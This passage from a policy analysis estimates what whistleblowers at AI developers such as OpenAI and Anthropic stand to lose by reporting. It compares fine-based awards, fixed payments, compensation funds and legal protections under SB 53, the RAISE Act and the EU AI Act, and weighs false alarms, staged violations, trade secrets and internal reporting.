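| EU AI Act, maximum for a company with $25 billion in revenue: $750 million | $75–225 million | $19–56 million |
| EU AI Act, one-hundredth of that maximum: $7.5 million | $750,000–2.25 million | $190,000–560,000 |

The EU rows use OpenAI's annualized revenue in July 2026, as reported in PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026). The last row matters because regulators seldom fine a company the maximum.

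Equity is the main thing a researcher could lose. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. At the time, its staff held about 1.03 billion stock units that they would receive only if they stayed long enough, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At the $83 price, those units were worth an average of about $16 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, though many probably hold much less.

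Suppose one engineer has $1 million in unvested shares and another has $16 million. If dismissed for reporting, each would lose those shares and about $280,000 in cash pay during a year out of work, assuming half of the $557,000 median pay that Ganz and Koch report is cash. Dismissal followed in at least 20% of the cases that Beri and Baker studied. At a 20% rate, the average loss from reporting would be about $260,000 for the first engineer and $3.3 million for the second.

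Neither an award under SB 53 nor one for a repeat violation of the RAISE Act would cover either loss. The modest EU fine would cover the smaller loss if the award share were at least about 14%, and the maximum fine would cover both many times over.

These figures overstate the loss in one way, because a new employer would probably offer shares too. But they leave out the lawyer's 30–40% of any award and the years of waiting. They also value an uncertain award at its average, which few people would do when risking their only career.

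An engineer who reports the company and keeps the job could still lose money. Counting stock options, Anthropic employees have claims on shares worth an average of $43.9 million per person, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. If a report lowered the share price by 1%, the average employee would lose about $440,000, which is more than the largest award for one SB 53 violation. The New York tax law had less effect at companies that granted more stock options, possibly because employees there also stood to lose money if the share price fell.

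### The penalty, payment or fund that would be enough

If an insider would receive 30% of a fine and has a one-in-four chance of success, each dollar of the fine is worth 7.5 cents to them on average. A fine of about $3.4 million would therefore cover the smaller loss, and one of about $43 million would cover the larger. If only one tip in 20 succeeded, the fines would have to be $17 million and $217 million.

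Even $217 million is less than 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which PitchBook puts at $47 billion. A state could therefore offer adequate awards if it replaced its flat cap on fines with a cap of 1% of revenue. But 1% of $47 billion is $470 million, a large fine for a late incident report. Officials would probably impose much less, which would reduce the awards too.

A fixed payment avoids this problem. The government could pay $1 million for any confirmed report that a developer had hidden an incident, whatever the size of the fine. It would only have to confirm the facts, so an insider with good evidence might have an even chance of being paid. The payment would then be worth $500,000 on average, almost twice the smaller loss. Covering the larger loss would take a payment of about $6.5 million. Ten payments of $1 million a year would cost about 14 cents for every $1,000 of OpenAI's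 and Anthropic's combined revenue, so a small levy on developers could fund them.

The government could instead set up a fund to replace the earnings and shares of people who lost their jobs for reporting. For the engineer with $1 million in shares, the fund would cost about the same on average as a reward that just covered the risk. The reward would be about $1 million, paid one time in four, and the fund would pay about $1.3 million one time in five. A cautious engineer would surely prefer the fund, because it would pay if they lost their job, while a reward might come when they had kept it. If 20 people reported each year and four lost their jobs, a limit of $5 million each would cap the annual cost at $20 million.

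A fund would leave an insider who spoke up no better off than one who stayed silent, so it would do little to persuade someone who didn't care about the danger. That may matter less in AI than in billing fraud, since people such as Daniel Kokotajlo have already risked large sums to speak.

### False alarms and staged violations

Critics worry that large payments would bring in false reports. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less for compliance than how often they succeed. This follows from Givati's model and is a good answer about deterrence. But false reports also take up staff time, and they could be very expensive if the agency halted a release while it investigated. If a company earns $25 billion a year, holding back a product that brings in a tenth of that would cost it about $48 million a week.

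The best way to limit false alarms is to pay only for confirmed violations and to keep the decision to halt a release separate from the reward. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points out that SEC whistleblowers must swear that their information is truthful. An oath would discourage lies, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from sincerely overestimating a danger, which is another reason to pay for confirmed violations rather than beliefs.

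An employee might also cause a violation in order to report it. IAPS considers this highly unlikely under the chip-smuggling bill, because awards come only from penalties collected from the wrongdoer. That makes it pointless for a company and an employee to stage a violation together, but an engineer acting alone could switch off a safeguard and leave the employer to pay the fine. The Senate's text of the bill does not expressly bar awards to someone who planned a violation, though officials could refuse to make one. An AI program should copy the tax law's rule on people who plan violations.

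### Trade secrets and national security

A tip about a dangerous model could contain information that a rival or a foreign government would want. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure, companies could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff, and that publishing details of a dangerous ability could help others reproduce it. A reward might also tempt people to copy more files than they need.

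A program could pay only for confidential reports to one secure office and refuse to pay anyone who took the model itself. Investigators rarely need the model, because they can use a log entry or the title of a test report to work out what to demand from the company. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, also argue that good design can avoid trade secret violations. Paying only for reports of legal violations helps, because federal trade secrets law already protects those reports if they are confidential.

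The office would still be an obvious target for spies because it would hold sensitive information from every leading developer. LawAI therefore suggests choosing an agency that has handled AI security information before, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security.

### Teams too small to hide in

A leading developer may employ thousands of people, but perhaps only ten have seen a particular test result. Filing through a lawyer hides the informant's name, yet the facts in the tip may still point to those ten. Four people in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and two later lost it. A company would also pay less to keep a small team silent, as the model of Buccirossi and colleagues implies.

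An agency could respond to a tip by sending every developer the same request for documents, so that no company could tell whether a tip had prompted it. Ganz and Koch would also protect people whom an employer wrongly suspects of reporting. They recommend California's rule, which presumes retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report.

These measures can't hide the one person who objected in every meeting. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing, and she denies the reason it gave. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right in such a dispute, and compensation would matter more to someone in her position than a promise of anonymity.

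### Waiting for a larger award

Fines often grow while a violation continues, and so does an award set as a percentage of them. If a company's fines rose from $1 million to $6 million over six months, an employee with a 30% share would earn $300,000 by reporting at once and $1.8 million by waiting.

Competition between informants reduces this temptation but may not remove it. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone else reports, an employee who waits six months still has a 53% chance of being first. Waiting is then worth about $960,000 on average, three times as much as reporting at once. If the agency cut the share to 10% for delay, waiting would be worth about $320,000, barely more than reporting at once. With a fixed payment of $300,000, waiting would be worth only $160,000.

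The employer may also report first. Under a Justice Department pilot program, companies can usually avoid prosecution if they report themselves within 120 days of an internal complaint and meet other conditions, and informants earn nothing for conduct the government already knows about (Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026)). An employee whose colleagues have already complained would therefore run a considerable risk of losing the reward by waiting.

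At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Few of them could have earned a percentage-based reward, so this is weak evidence about how whistleblowers would behave if they were offered one. A year is also a long time when AI companies release new models every few months.

### Reporting inside the company

AI companies depend on staff who argue openly about safety. Testers report problems every day as part of the job. A company that suspected them of collecting evidence for a reward claim might show test results to fewer people, which could make its models more dangerous.

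The evidence from existing programs is fairly reassuring about internal reporting. The study of qui tam rulings found no detectable fall in it, and IAPS reports that three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had tried internal channels first. But in Iwasaki's model, internal reporting collapses once rewards become very large, as a $225 million award from an EU-sized fine would be. A $10 million cap would reduce that danger and still offer ten times what the engineer with $1 million in shares needs.

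The SEC also pays people who complain internally first, even if the company then reports itself. An AI program could copy this and treat the date of the internal complaint as the date of the tip.

A reward scheme for AI companies shouldn't copy the chip bill's 120-day wait for compliance staff and internal auditors. Safety testers do similar work, so a rule like this might cover them. A company could release a dangerous model long before the 120 days were up. The bill makes exceptions for obstruction and serious financial harm but has none for danger to life.

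### Which design suits which violation

| Design | Best suited to | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Qui tam suit | False claims to government customers | The complaint usually becomes public, and the constitutional dispute continues |
| Agency award | Large violations by companies that can pay | Worth little where fines are small |
| Fixed payment | Unreported incidents and skipped tests | Officials must choose the amount and find the money |
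| Compensation for lost earnings | Reports of serious danger that cost someone a job | Officials must decide why the company fired the person |
| Protection alone | Honest warnings that may be wrong | Help comes late, and does little about a damaged reputation |

Qui tam suits already cover false assurances to federal customers. Extending them to safety rules would let insiders act when officials lacked the staff or expertise, which makes the idea attractive for AI. But judges would have to settle technical disputes, and opponents could raise the Article II objections that the Eleventh Circuit left open in Zafirov's case. A state could avoid those objections by passing its own law, as New York did for tax, because Article II applies only to the federal government.

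Agency awards work best when fines grow with the size of the violation, as export fines do. IAPS estimates that a possible $1 billion fine against the chipmaker TSMC, whose chips reached Huawei through front companies, could have produced a $300 million award for whoever discovered the violation. The SEC program also becomes more useful as AI companies go public. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. A company's false claim about its safeguards in an offering of that size could easily lead to a sanction above the SEC's $1 million threshold for awards.

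An agency funded by the fines it collects may pursue them too eagerly. The Senate's text lets the Commerce Department spend leftover money from whistleblower cases on general enforcement once it has paid all outstanding awards. IAPS wants to restrict the fund to awards and the program's core work, so that officials have no reason to seek unjust penalties. Fixed payments from a levy would avoid the problem, because the office's income wouldn't depend on the violations it found.

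For hidden incidents and skipped tests, a fixed payment seems better than a percentage because the evidence is quick to check, the fines are small, and an early report is worth much more than a late one. The scheme should also compensate whistleblowers for their financial losses, which SB 53 doesn't explicitly let them recover, as two whistleblower lawyers point out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). The fund could pay a dismissed employee promptly and then try to recover the money from the employer.

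For a researcher who believes a model is dangerous, protection matters more than a reward. LawAI argues that protection places little burden on companies because it imposes no new safety duties. But it has to cover immigration status as well as jobs, since many AI staff aren't US citizens and could lose their visas if they are fired. Ganz and Koch propose letting these workers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their report. They also describe Third Opinion, an AIWI service through which insiders can anonymously consult independent experts without revealing confidential information. A researcher could use it to find out whether others share the concern before risking a career over it.
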